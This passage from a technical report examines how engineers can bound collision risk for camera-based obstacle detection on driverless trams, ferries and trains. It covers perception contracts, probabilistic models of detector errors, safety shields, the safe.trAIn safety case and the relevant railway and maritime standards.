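|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (independent) | 1 frame | $10^{-14}$ |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 0.008% |
| 0.9 | 1 second | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 3.7% |

Engineers can estimate $r$ from recordings of whole approaches, but not from a test set of unrelated photographs.

Even a very low miss rate allows dangerous runs of missed frames. A detector that misses 0.1 per cent of frames misses 36 an hour. If all 36 are consecutive, the tram travels 50 m without detecting anyone.

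A tram that starts to brake $s$ metres too late and decelerates at $a$ hits the pedestrian at a speed of $\sqrt{2as}$. The impact speed is 6.6 km/h if the tram brakes one frame too late and 21 km/h if it brakes one second too late. The emergency brake could prevent both collisions, because it stops the tram in 32 m, but it may injure standing passengers.

### Perception contracts

To prove a bound on collisions, engineers have to model a loop in which the vehicle's position affects the camera image, the network's output affects the brakes, and the brakes affect the next position. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to do this. Cameras and large networks are too complex to include in full, so most methods replace them with a simpler relation between the true state of the world and the network's estimate of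 it.

A perception contract describes that relation as a worst case. For each true state $x$, such as a pedestrian's distance, it gives a set $M(x)$ of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every permitted environment, the network's estimate lies in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever estimates in $M(x)$ its controller receives.

Suppose a tram brakes as soon as it reports a pedestrian at 100 m or less. The contract allows the detector to overestimate the distance by up to $e$ metres and to miss up to $k$ frames in a row. If the pedestrian stands still and the brakes act at once, the tram stops in time as long as

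$$100 - e - 1.4\,(k+1) \ge 80.4$$

The 1 is there because the reported distance can drop below 100 m just after a frame. With $e = 5$, the detector may miss nine frames in a row but not ten.

The correctness condition is an ordinary problem in control theory. Conformance is harder to establish because it compares the estimate with the pedestrian's actual position. A proof about the network alone cannot show it, so engineers test it on labelled data.

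Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the method to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A network finds marked points on the runway, and software calculates the aircraft's position from them. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample many positions and lighting conditions, and fit a contract that contains a chosen share of the network's estimates.
2. Calculate every path the aircraft could take if its estimates can lie anywhere within the contract.
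3. If some paths leave the safe corridor, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove the lighting conditions with large errors and start again.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a range of light levels and sun angles for which every path allowed by the contract stayed in the corridor. But the proof requires the contract to contain every estimate, and it contained only 92.4 per cent of those sampled. At ten frames per second, estimates would violate the contract about three times every four seconds. All 30 simulated landings within this range were safe, although one left the predicted region. Thirty safe landings show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

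For a racing drone in fog and changing light, the contract contained 72.4 per cent of the estimates. All 20 simulated flights inside the approved conditions were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside them were unsafe. The method therefore separated safe conditions from unsafe ones well, even though its proof was incomplete. Li and colleagues note that the results hold in service only if operating conditions have the same distribution as the samples.

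A moving vehicle cannot check a contract directly because it has no access to the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore maps each estimate to its possible error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) infers which states fit the observations and chooses the action for the riskiest of them. If the tram in the example detects a pedestrian at 104 m, the person could be at 99 m, so the tram brakes. An empty frame gives no distance to correct, and under this contract it takes ten in a row to rule out a pedestrian within detection range.

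### Probabilities from a confusion matrix

A worst-case contract treats a rare error like a common one. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, use error probabilities instead. They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. They ran it on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one heading with another. The table gives each count as a percentage of its row total.

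| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5 | 30.4 | 2.1 |
| Left | 4.3 | 95.7 | 0 |
| Right | 37.7 | 10.7 | 51.6 |

These percentages become the probabilities in a Markov chain, the kind of model that Gleirscher and colleagues used for redundant channels. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true heading, the controller responds to that estimate, and the aircraft moves. If an aircraft on the centre line already points right and the network reads its heading as left, the controller turns it further right, which in this model takes it past the permitted 35 degrees. The network reads a straight heading as left almost three times as often, but the aircraft can recover from that error at the next step.

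A model checker took less than 0.1 seconds to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps. Calculating a confidence interval for such results was much slower, and the team could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

The model assumes that conditions do not change and draws each step's error independently of the last, so it understates the effect of fog. The system has a guard that rejects suspicious images, takes another picture and aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejects 17.9 per cent of images, so the chance of ten consecutive rejections in the model is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, but if fog causes the guard to reject every image, the system is certain to abort.

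For object detectors, Mitra and colleagues describe separate confusion matrices for different distances. A tram needs them because missing a pedestrian at 150 m matters much less than missing one at 85 m.

### Probability intervals

Engineers can only estimate these probabilities from data. An interval Markov decision process gives each one a range, and the model checker searches the ranges for the combination with the worst result.

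In this invented model, a tram travelling at 50 km/h approaches a pedestrian on the rails. The detector can find the person from 122 m, three seconds before the tram reaches the point where it must brake. The detector gets one look per second, and the weather can change between looks. If all three looks fail, the tram brakes too late.

| Quantity | Recorded | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
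| The approach begins in fog | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 1.2 to 3.1% |
| A look in clear air misses the person | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 0.5 to 1.8% |
| A look in fog misses the person | 24 of 40 | 60% | 43 to 75% |
| Clear air turns to fog before the next look | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.2 to 1.2% |
| Fog lasts until the next look | 38 of 40 | 95% | 83 to 99% |

Nearly all the risk comes from approaches that begin in fog and stay in it. With the estimates, their probability of late braking is

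$$0.02 \times 0.6 \times (0.95 \times 0.6)^2 = 0.39\%$$

The other paths through the model add almost nothing. The next table shows how the result changes with what the engineers know.

| Assumption | Probability of late braking |
|---|---|
| Three independent looks with the average miss rate of 2.2 per cent | 0.001% |
| Clear and fog states, with the estimates | 0.39% |
| Clear and fog states, worst values in the intervals | 1.3% |
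| The same, with no data on how often the detector misses people in fog | 3.1% |
| Worst values in the intervals, but 20 per cent of approaches begin in fog | 8.4% |

With 20 pedestrians an hour, of whom one in 1,000 would not move away, the bound of 1.3 per cent gives up to

$$20 \times 0.013 \times 0.001 = 2.6 \times 10^{-4}$$

collisions an hour, or one every 3,800 hours. Slowing down helps because it gives the detector more time. At 20 km/h, the tram can stop in 13 m and gets 19 looks instead of three. If fog is present at the start, the worst-case chance of staying in it and missing every look falls from 42 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But that figure assumes that 19 looks in the same fog fail independently, which is hard to believe for a person in a grey coat.

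Because each interval has its own 5 per cent chance of error, the engineers can be only 75 per cent confident that all five are right. If they never saw clear air turn to fog in 1,000 observations, the interval for that transition would run from zero to about 0.3 per cent. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that intervals which include zero make verification harder and require a different kind of algorithm. Dropping such transitions from the model makes verification faster but assumes that the events never happen.

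### Checking the intervals against new conditions

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a test of whether the intervals still hold in a new environment. Their guarantee uses three probabilities:

- $\alpha$ limits the chance that the intervals, calculated from the original data, fail to contain the true probabilities.
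- $\beta$ is the highest probability of an unsafe run that the intervals allow.
- $\gamma$ is the probability, given new data, that the error rates in the new environment lie outside the intervals.

With confidence $1-\gamma$, the system in the new environment is then safe with probability at least $1-\beta$. Suppose the tram's detector misses the person in 30 of 40 looks in November fog. If every miss rate was equally likely beforehand, the true rate now has a 44 per cent chance of lying above the old interval. So $\gamma$ is at least 0.44, and the bound calculated from the old intervals is of little use in November.

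Peper and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to gain momentum in a valley to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from noisy images. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 estimates in each. From two starting states, the car reaches the top within 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.9991.

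In both of those starts, the car is already on the final slope at high speed, only three or four steps from the goal, so the figure is weak evidence about the climb out of the valley. The team also validated the mountain car only with the same image noise as in the original data. They tested changed conditions in a simpler task, where a simulated vehicle heads for a waypoint without using images. There, $1-\gamma$ was between 0.65 and 0.78 in unchanged conditions and zero in all ten shifted ones. Even the smallest of those shifts cut the success rate from 100 to about 50 per cent. The team excluded milder shifts from the comparison because they could not conclusively label them as inside or outside the model.

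An assessor should examine how the method combines its tiles. The experiments report the median confidence over all tiles, so almost half the tiles could have lower confidence, including the tile for a distant pedestrian in fog. The published algorithm also divides $\alpha$ among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles, so with $\alpha = 0.05$, about 50 of the 1,008 tiles could have a wrong interval.

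The bound also depends on the size of the tiles. In the waypoint task, doubling the tile width cut the proven probability of success from 0.9998 to 0.036, although the vehicle and its errors were the same. A poor bound may therefore come from a coarse model rather than a dangerous vehicle.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model of what the vehicle would observe in each state to calculate bounds on those observations, the controller's actions and the resulting movement. The result depends on whether the learned model can produce everything the real camera might record.

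### Certificate checkers and shields

Engineers can also restrict what the vehicle does with a doubtful detection. A certificate checker is a small program that accepts a network's result only if it can confirm that result by simpler means. A shield blocks actions that are unsafe according to a formal model of the vehicle.

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) combines a checker with a shield for a train in a shunting yard, where a YOLOv8 network reads the signals. The checker crops the image to the network's bounding box and looks for features of the expected signal, such as its outlines. If it does not find them, it rejects the detection. The shield has a map of all the signals and ignores detections anywhere else. If the network finds no signal where the map has one, the shield does not let the train move past that point.

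The team used real images from the line to run 500 simulations of each combination. A run counted as safe if it never reached a situation in which an accident might happen.

| Protection | Safe runs | Average distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221 |
| Shield | 82.8% | 248 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 217 |
| Shield, with a checker that never rejects stop signals | 80.4% | 247 |

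Without protection, the train was safe only because it halted at the first false stop signal and went no further. Adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. The checker removed every false detection but also rejected many correct ones. In some runs, the train correctly read a proceed signal, which then changed to stop. When the checker rejected the new reading, the shield no longer intervened, and the train ran past the signal.

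These percentages are not accident rates, because the simulation changed something in the yard, such as a signal, in a quarter of its steps. It also picked a new random image each time, so errors did not persist as they would in fog. The results are still good evidence that two safety mechanisms can interact badly, and that engineers should test them together.

Neither mechanism carries over directly to pedestrians. The checker examines only reported detections, and no map contains the positions of people. A more useful certificate for a tram would show that the track is empty, for example through lidar echoes from the rails out to the braking distance. A simple program could check those echoes, although it could still miss a person lying between two measured points.

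*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield that works without access to the true state. It tracks every probability distribution over states that fits the observations and the error intervals, and allows an action only if that action is safe enough under all of them.

A tram could use the same idea. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a person on the next stretch of track, false alarms never occur, and the shield allows full speed only when that chance is below 0.5 per cent. In clear air, one look that detects no one is enough. In fog, the tram needs two such looks at the estimated miss rate of 60 per cent, and three at the upper limit of 75 per cent, because each is then weaker evidence that the track is clear.

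Another advantage of separate error rates for each state is that the miss rate at each distance stays the same if engineers make the tram slow down earlier. The tram will then spend more time at some distances and less at others, which can invalidate a conformal guarantee that averages over all distances. A change in the weather can alter the miss rates, however, and then the shield's guarantee holds only if they remain within the intervals. The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. Scarbro and Mangal's guaranteed version did not scale to their largest models, and the faster version has no such guarantee.

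### Vessels

A tram avoids hitting a pedestrian if it stops before reaching them, but a stopped ferry can still drift into a collision. The Greenhopper harbour bus needs about 17.5 m to stop from 3 knots, and Enevoldsen and colleagues used a length of at least 25 m to calculate its safety margins around other vessels. If the ferry stops 7.5 m from a moored boat, a current of half a metre per second can carry it into the boat in 15 seconds. A drifting kayak moves with the same current, so the danger also depends on whether the other object is fixed.

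The ferry needs about 23 seconds to stop if it slows down evenly, and other vessels keep moving during that time. A contract for the ferry therefore has to limit errors in its estimates of other vessels' speed and direction, as well as their distance.

It also has to limit errors in the vessel's type. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way. If a motorboat approaches from port, the ferry may keep its course and expect the motorboat to turn. If the approaching boat is under sail, the ferry normally has to give way. A ferry that mistakes a sailing boat for a motorboat will hold its course, and the sailing boat may hold its course too.

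The Greenhopper's planner represents these duties as forbidden zones around other vessels, with a different shape for each kind of encounter, and rejects any route that enters one. A classification error therefore changes which routes count as safe. Local law affects how much information about vessel types a contract needs. Enevoldsen and colleagues note that a ferry crossing the Rhine must yield to all other traffic, so a contract there needs less. In Denmark, only three ferry routes have such a duty.

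We found no published proof that derives a collision bound from a harbour vessel's measured perception errors. Separate studies cover parts of the problem. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) addresses formal compliance with the traffic rules. Shyshova and colleagues calculated speed limits from detection distances, but used curves from other publications. The published test of the Greenhopper's planner simulated the output of the vessel's combined sensors, so it did not show how errors in real images would change the route.

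A first proof could cover a single fixed crossing. It would need intervals for how often the system misses a boat or gets its type or speed wrong in each permitted kind of weather. It would also need a model of wind and current, and a safe fallback for every point on the route.

### Errors that the proof inherits

Any of these bounds can be false, even if the calculation is correct, when its model of perception is wrong. For example, the fog may be denser than in the data, or misses may last longer than the model allows. More computing power does not correct such errors. In the tram model, suppose the detector had found the person in all 40 looks in fog. The upper limit on its miss rate there would be 7.2 per cent, and the chance of three misses in a row under the model would be at most 0.04 per cent. Most of that reduction comes from assuming that the looks fail independently, which cannot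 be established from 40 separate looks.

The argument for contracts is that they show which errors matter. The tram can tolerate nine missed frames in a row but not ten, and it can tolerate any underestimate of the distance, though it will then brake too early. An engineer who knows this can look for long runs of misses instead of trying to improve average precision. Mitra and colleagues describe a method for deriving such requirements before anyone has chosen a network. It starts from the vehicle and its controller, assumes that perception may return anything, and calculates the weakest condition on perception's outputs that keeps the vehicle safe.

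The landing study shows the benefit. Its algorithm rejected a range of conditions with near-normal overall light and the sun at a particular angle. The team found that glare was hiding the marked points on the runway. The system worked at the same sun angle when the light was dimmer.

That is a strong argument for using contracts during design, but the number at the end of the calculation still needs its own evidence from operation. Engineers can get some by driving the complete tram towards dummies in real fog and recording how often it starts to brake too late. If this happens in more than 1.3 per cent of approaches over a representative mix of weather, and chance cannot explain the excess, the model is wrong, regardless of what the model checker has proved.

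## Assembling the safety case and judging it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers start from a top claim, such as "the ferry strikes a kayak less than once in ten million operating hours", and split it into smaller claims until checkable evidence supports each one. Many projects draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has standard symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence.

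### A claim table for a harbour ferry

A table can present the same argument. This invented example is for a ferry that crosses a harbour at 3 knots, within weather limits like those set earlier.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Check in service | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry sails only in permitted weather | Calibration records for the fog and light sensors | Fog in mid-channel is no denser than at the quays | Compare the quay sensors with one on the ferry | The ferry stays at the quay |
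| Permitted haze hides at most 5 per cent of the kayaks that the detector finds in clear air | Proofs for all 59 photographs in a random sample | The haze formula matches real haze | Paired test with an anchored dummy each season | Raise the visibility limit |
| The detector misses at most 1 per cent of kayaks in each group of conditions | 299 encounters per group without a miss | Future kayaks resemble the recorded ones | Send dummy kayaks across the route every week | Suspend service in that group and recalibrate |
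| The monitor flags at least 95 per cent of listed unfamiliar objects | Alarms for 59 objects drawn at random from the list | The list resembles what drifts into the harbour | Compare the list with incident reports | Extend the list and repeat the test |
| The ferry stops within 20 m | Emergency-stop trials | Load, wind and current stay within the range of the trials | Measure every hard stop | Reduce speed |
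| A remote operator responds within 30 seconds | Unannounced drills | The radio link works and the operator is free | Log link delays and response times | The ferry holds position without waiting |

Checks in service can be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose staff send out 20 dummy kayaks a week and the miss rate has risen from 1 to 5 per cent. The chance of at least one miss in a given week is now 64 per cent, but it was already 18 per cent at the old rate. A single miss should therefore start an investigation, and the ferry should run under stricter limits until it ends.

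### Why the numbers cannot simply be multiplied

If the detector misses 1 per cent of kayaks and the monitor overlooks 5 per cent of unfamiliar objects, it is tempting to multiply the two and claim a rate of 0.05 per cent. But the two percentages describe different encounters. The correct calculation adds up the conditions $c$, each with its share $w_c$ of demands:

$$P(\text{miss, no alarm}) = \sum_c w_c\,P(\text{miss} \mid c)\,P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{miss}, c)$$

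Suppose 98 per cent of demands involve familiar kayaks. The monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs, so it almost never raises an alarm for them, even when the detector misses one. In the other 2 per cent, the monitor overlooks 5 per cent of objects, and the detector misses 30 per cent of those. The result is

$$0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.30 = 1.0\%$$

which is 20 times the product.

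Engineers can multiply the detector's upper limit by the monitor's if they measure the monitor on the detector's own misses, in the same conditions. If the monitor raises an alarm for 240 of 300 missed kayaks, the upper limit on the share it overlooks is about 24 per cent. With a detector limit of 1 per cent, the combined limit is 0.24 per cent. Each limit has 95 per cent confidence, so the combined limit has at least 90 per cent. At a miss rate of 1 per cent, though, collecting 300 misses takes about 30,000 encounters.

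The miss rate and the share of encounters without a proof can be added but not multiplied, because an encounter without a proof is not necessarily a miss. If the detector misses at most 1 per cent of kayaks in clear air, and at most 5 per cent of encounters lack a proof for haze, then it misses at most 6 per cent in any permitted haze. This bound is weaker than the direct bound of 1 per cent, but it doesn't depend on how often haze occurs. It does require the haze formula to be accurate and the photographs to represent the encounters.

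### How safe.trAIn structured its argument

The safe.trAIn project built an example safety case for a driverless regional train between January 2022 and March 2025. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes its two levels. The upper level covers the whole obstacle detection system and follows EN 50129, the European railway standard for safety cases, with additions for machine learning. The lower level has Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) trees for the AI components.

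The trees follow a method from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which starts from known weaknesses of AI systems. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, list 22 such concerns for the train. Engineers then proceed as follows:

1. Select the concerns that apply to the system.
2. Break each one down into goals for this particular use.
3. Turn each goal into a requirement that a test or review can confirm.
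4. Apply countermeasures and measurements during development and operation, and compare the results with the requirements.

One concern is inaccurate labels in the training and test data. The project split this concern into three goals and checked labels by hand and automatically.

A list of known weaknesses is a good starting point for engineers, but Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that such lists may be incomplete. They also found it hard to set pass marks, because the effect of one weakness on the safety of the whole train is often unclear. They recommend that a team of railway, safety and AI experts set them.

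The overall strategy has five "pillars": a suitable development process, analysis of redundant channels, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring in operation. Zeller says the pillars can compensate for each other's weaknesses. That is plausible for finding faults, but only testing measures the miss rate. Highlighting the pixels behind a detection may reveal that a network relies on the wrong cues, but it doesn't reduce the 299 encounters needed to show a miss rate of 1 per cent.

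The project could not show that it had dealt with four of the concerns:

- Differences between synthetic and real data. Methods for measuring the gap exist, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that demonstrates its absence.
- Rare cases. The project lacked a way to identify them all and a reliable monitor for unfamiliar scenes.
- Uncertainty in the model's outputs, which Zeller and Schnitzer say the project did not address.
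- Changes in the data over time. Monitors for this exist, but nobody had applied them to the train.

Distribution shift is central to three of these and contributes to the fourth. The project also set aside "concept drift", a change in what counts as an obstacle or how it looks, because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That assumption is too optimistic for a tram or ferry. Rental scooters became common within a few years, and the grey spots in the earlier harbour example were more often swimmers in July than in April.

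### What the assessors found

Three German testing organisations assessed the example. Röhrig (2025), writing for TÜV Rheinland in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, reports that the detection performance was not yet good enough for the intended use. He was not convinced by the choice of pass marks, the number of tests or how well the tests represented real operation. It was also unclear whether the system's several detectors performed better in combination than individually. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* adds that the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 m.

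Meller and colleagues, who work for the manufacturer Siemens Mobility, are more positive. They write that the assessment found the approach plausible and that the project validated its technical concepts in realistic scenarios. Both accounts can be true, since the assessors supported the method but criticised how fully the project had carried it out. The accounts differ on redundancy, however, because Meller and colleagues describe dissimilar detection paths as part of the design, while Röhrig writes that the project considered them but did not implement them. A new project should therefore reuse the structure of this safety case but produce its own evidence.

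The assessors were also members of the project, and TÜV Rheinland had led the work on the requirements. An operator who wants approval for a real train would need a more independent assessor, although Röhrig's criticism does not appear lenient.

### What was missing from the railway rules

The project reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources. According to Meller and colleagues, there was too little practical experience with most of them to say how to apply them at a given safety integrity level. EN 50716, the standard for railway software, lists AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at all four levels. Röhrig explains that a developer may still use them with a specific justification, but would fail to meet many of the standard's other requirements.

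Thomas and Conrad explain why those requirements do not fit neural networks. Railway engineers trace each piece of code to the requirement it fulfils, but no single parameter in a network corresponds to a requirement such as "detect people lying down". Engineers also check that their tests have run every part of the code. A network performs almost the same operations on every image, so a test on one random photograph can run most of the code, but engineers learn nothing from it about the miss rate.

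In conventional software, careful design and analysis can prevent many systematic errors. Röhrig writes that only targeted tests can reveal the new kinds of error in machine learning, and that engineers sometimes can't correct one error without causing others. The project therefore added a "section 2½" to the technical part of the safety case, listing the system's uncertainties and especially the dangerous errors that remain. This is useful because an assessor can compare the listed errors with the ODD and exclude the conditions that cause them.

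Röhrig also argues that regularly repeating the same test on an unchanged network does not justify a weaker safety requirement, although regular testing can do so for hardware. A brake that passes a monthly test is less likely to fail that month, but the repeated test reveals nothing new about the network.

A safety case also needs evidence that its software tools are suitable. TÜV NORD points out that a network's behaviour comes from the training process, so a fault in the training software can end up in the product and is hard to find. The project did not examine whether its tools were suitable. Verifiers need such evidence as well, since most of the tools in the 2026 verification competition made at least one error.

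Röhrig concludes that assessing AI relies less on checking conformity with rules and more on the assessor's expertise. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same ferry, which is a good reason to publish the claim table and the test data.

### What CONTROL aims to add

The 24 partners in the CONTROL project want a vehicle to assess continuously whether it can operate safely, and to slow down or avoid an obstacle when it is unsure. They are also developing a common way to include uncertainty in road and rail safety cases. According to Fraunhofer IKS, the project has a budget of 29 million euros and runs from October 2025 to September 2028.

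Fraunhofer IKS is working on a tool that measures disagreement between camera, lidar and radar and estimates the remaining risk. This could help when fog hides a pedestrian from the camera but not from the radar. If all three sensors miss the pedestrian, there is no disagreement to measure, so the safety case would still need a bound on how often that happens.

Some rail projects avoid neural networks in safety functions for now. Meller and colleagues report that AutomatedTrain, a project on driverless trips to and from the depot, uses no AI for obstacle detection. That makes approval under existing standards easier, but conventional software still needs its own measured miss rate in fog.

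### Autonomous ships and remote operations centres

Among the studies discussed so far, the fallback trial on the ferry milliAmpere is the closest maritime counterpart to safe.trAIn. The trial used a draft of the MASS Code, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) has since adopted. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026 and aims for safety comparable to that of conventional vessels.

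The IMO's code for autonomous ships (the MASS Code) does not cover harbour ferries. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes the code as applying to large cargo ships that trade internationally, and *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the IMO has postponed the question of passenger vessels. A ferry operator therefore has to agree the basis for approval with the national authority, though the code is a sensible model for that agreement.

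According to Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, attention is moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Remote operations centres, from which people on shore monitor or control ships, are central to this shift. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not on board, as MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* explains. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, reports that an earlier IMO review had found the master's legal role, remote operators' duties and liability unresolved. Making someone responsible for a ship does not show that they can act in time.

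Suppose one operator supervises three ferries, each of which raises four alarms an hour, and each alarm takes two minutes to resolve. For any one ferry, the other two occupy the operator for 16 minutes an hour, so 27 per cent of its alarms arrive when the operator is busy. Fog could make this far worse, because all three ferries may raise alarms at once. Drills should therefore include simultaneous alarms, and they should also include a broken radio link.

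An operator who waits for alarms also can't compensate for an obstacle that both the detector and the monitor miss. Someone who watches the video continuously might see it, but the safety case would then need that person's miss rate, measured in the same fog and through the same camera.

### The case against learning after approval

A network that keeps learning in service could adapt to new boats and weather. But learning changes its parameters after the assessor has approved it, while the test results and proofs apply to the old ones. If 100 ferries each learn from their own journeys, the fleet soon runs 100 different networks, and experience with one is no longer direct evidence about the others.

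Unnoticed misses also distort the feedback used for retraining, as they do for a self-adjusting threshold. If the ferry stores an image of a missed kayak as empty water, training on that image makes further misses more likely. Learning to recognise summer traffic can also make the network perform worse in winter, and nobody would notice until then.

A network whose parameters never change becomes outdated, as supporters of continuous learning argue. Operators can solve this by collecting data in service, retraining on shore and releasing a new version only after testing it. Under safe.trAIn, every change to the model or the data must go through the whole assurance process. A limited exception is reasonable for a self-adjusting confidence threshold, provided the safety case covers every value the threshold can take and the labels arrive promptly.

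### What the standards and laws require

None of the main standards and laws requires a formal proof about a neural network, and none sets a miss rate for obstacle detection.

| Rule | Status and date | Numerical bound | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 and EN 50129, railway safety | In use; current EN 50129 from 2018 | A range of hourly failure rates for each integrity level | Not required |
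| EN 50716, railway software, successor to EN 50128 | Published in 2023 | None | Optional for conventional software |
| ISO 21448, road vehicles that cause harm without a technical fault | Published in June 2022 | The manufacturer sets its own targets | Not required |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Specification from December 2024 | No fixed value | Not required |
| UL 4600, safety cases for autonomous products | First edition 2020, third edition 2023; voluntary | The developer sets its own indicators | Not required |
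| IMO MASS Code, cargo ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026; binding version planned for 2032 | None; safety comparable to conventional ships | Not required |
| DNV's guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships | First issued in 2018; guidance | None; safety at least equivalent to conventional ships | Not required |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; high-risk duties do not yet apply | None; "appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Not required |

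DNV is a classification society, a private body that sets technical rules for ships and inspects them. ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to build an assurance argument for AI, but Zeller and Schnitzer note that it does not specify the safety requirements the AI must meet. Under these rules, the developer proposes a number and the assessor accepts or rejects it.

UL 4600 offers the most direct guidance on safety cases for autonomous vehicles. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) called its advice practical but considered full certification of a train sign classifier out of reach at the time. Gleirscher and colleagues write that the US Department of Transportation has approved UL 4600, with two other standards, for certifying autonomous road vehicles. This overstates its status, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and UL 4600 is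 not one of those standards.

The EU AI Act applies to main-line trains, cars and approved marine equipment mainly through existing EU laws for these products. It amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under them. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to these products, although Zeller calls AI-based train perception a high-risk application.

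Street trams and harbour ferries fit this scheme poorly. The EU directive on railway interoperability excludes trams. The marine equipment directive covers only equipment that international conventions require on board, which may not include a camera-based detector. A tram's detector might count as a safety component in the operation of road traffic, which is a separate high-risk category. Operators should get a legal opinion on how their detector is classified before they design the safety case.

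### Questions for an assessor

The order of these questions matters because a good answer to a later question cannot make up for a claim's failure on an earlier one.

| | Question | Sign of a weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What exactly counts as a miss, and where does the target come from? | "99 per cent accurate", with no definition of a demand |
| 2 | For which images or encounters does the claim hold? | No stated input set, or only the name of a dataset |
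| 3 | How many independent encounters support it? | Frames counted as independent trials |
| 4 | Who chose the thresholds, and on which data? | Thresholds tuned on the test data |
| 5 | How much change does the bound allow, and who set that limit? | A radius chosen after the results |
| 6 | How often do the channels and the monitor fail together? | Separate rates multiplied without a joint test |
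| 7 | Who checks each assumption in service, and what does the vehicle do if it fails? | An alarm with no tested response |
| 8 | Is the version on board the one the engineers tested? | A software update without recalibration |

Repeated use of one test set can make a weak detector look good. Suppose engineers train 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 1 per cent, and test them all on the same 299 encounters. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of missing nothing. If the versions' misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one version misses nothing is 64 per cent. An assessor should ask how many versions were tested, including the ones that failed.

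If engineers choose the radius (the assumed limit on distribution shift) after the test, they can nearly always find one that makes last winter's results fit the bound. That fit is little evidence that the bound will hold next winter. A dated document that fixes the radius and the evidence for it before the test is much more convincing.

For question 8, the vehicle can compare a digital fingerprint of its software and parameters with the approved one every time it starts. The check takes seconds and also detects a network that somebody has converted to 8-bit numbers without telling the assessor.

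### What to redo after a change

| Change | What engineers must redo | What they can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Same camera, refitted | Alignment check, detection distances for marked targets | Everything else, if the results match |
| New camera model | Thresholds, miss rates, proofs, monitor and joint tests | Stopping trials |
| New route | Shares of conditions, demands per hour, map, local objects, the monitor's familiar images | Proofs for individual photographs, and miss rates that local tests confirm |
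| New season | Shares of conditions, a labelled sample, tests in conditions not yet recorded | Miss rates in conditions that have not changed |
| New model version or conversion to 8-bit numbers | Thresholds, miss rates, proofs, monitor and joint tests | Stopping trials, and labelled recordings that nobody used for training or tuning |

The old proofs remain true after a camera change, but they cover images that the new camera would not produce. Engineers can save some work by mounting both cameras side by side and checking whether the detector misses the same obstacles with each.

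A short test on a new route can reveal a large problem but cannot confirm a strict bound. If the detector finds all 59 kayaks in a test at a new harbour, the upper limit on its miss rate there is still 5 per cent. Relying on the old figure of 1 per cent requires either an argument that the two harbours are alike or 299 recorded encounters without a miss.

A new model version requires more testing than any other change. Each encounter counts towards six of the 18 broad groups described earlier, so a 1 per cent bound for each group takes at least 897 encounters. At ten staged encounters an hour, this takes about 90 hours, spread over many days and in the right weather. Releasing a new version every month would require almost 11,000 encounters a year.

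Meller and colleagues' automated process can quickly update the calculations and documents for a new version of the network, but it can't supply new encounters with obstacles. The recorded encounters become weaker test evidence each time engineers use the results to improve the network. An operator should reserve some recordings for the final test of one version, and replace them once engineers have seen which obstacles that version missed.
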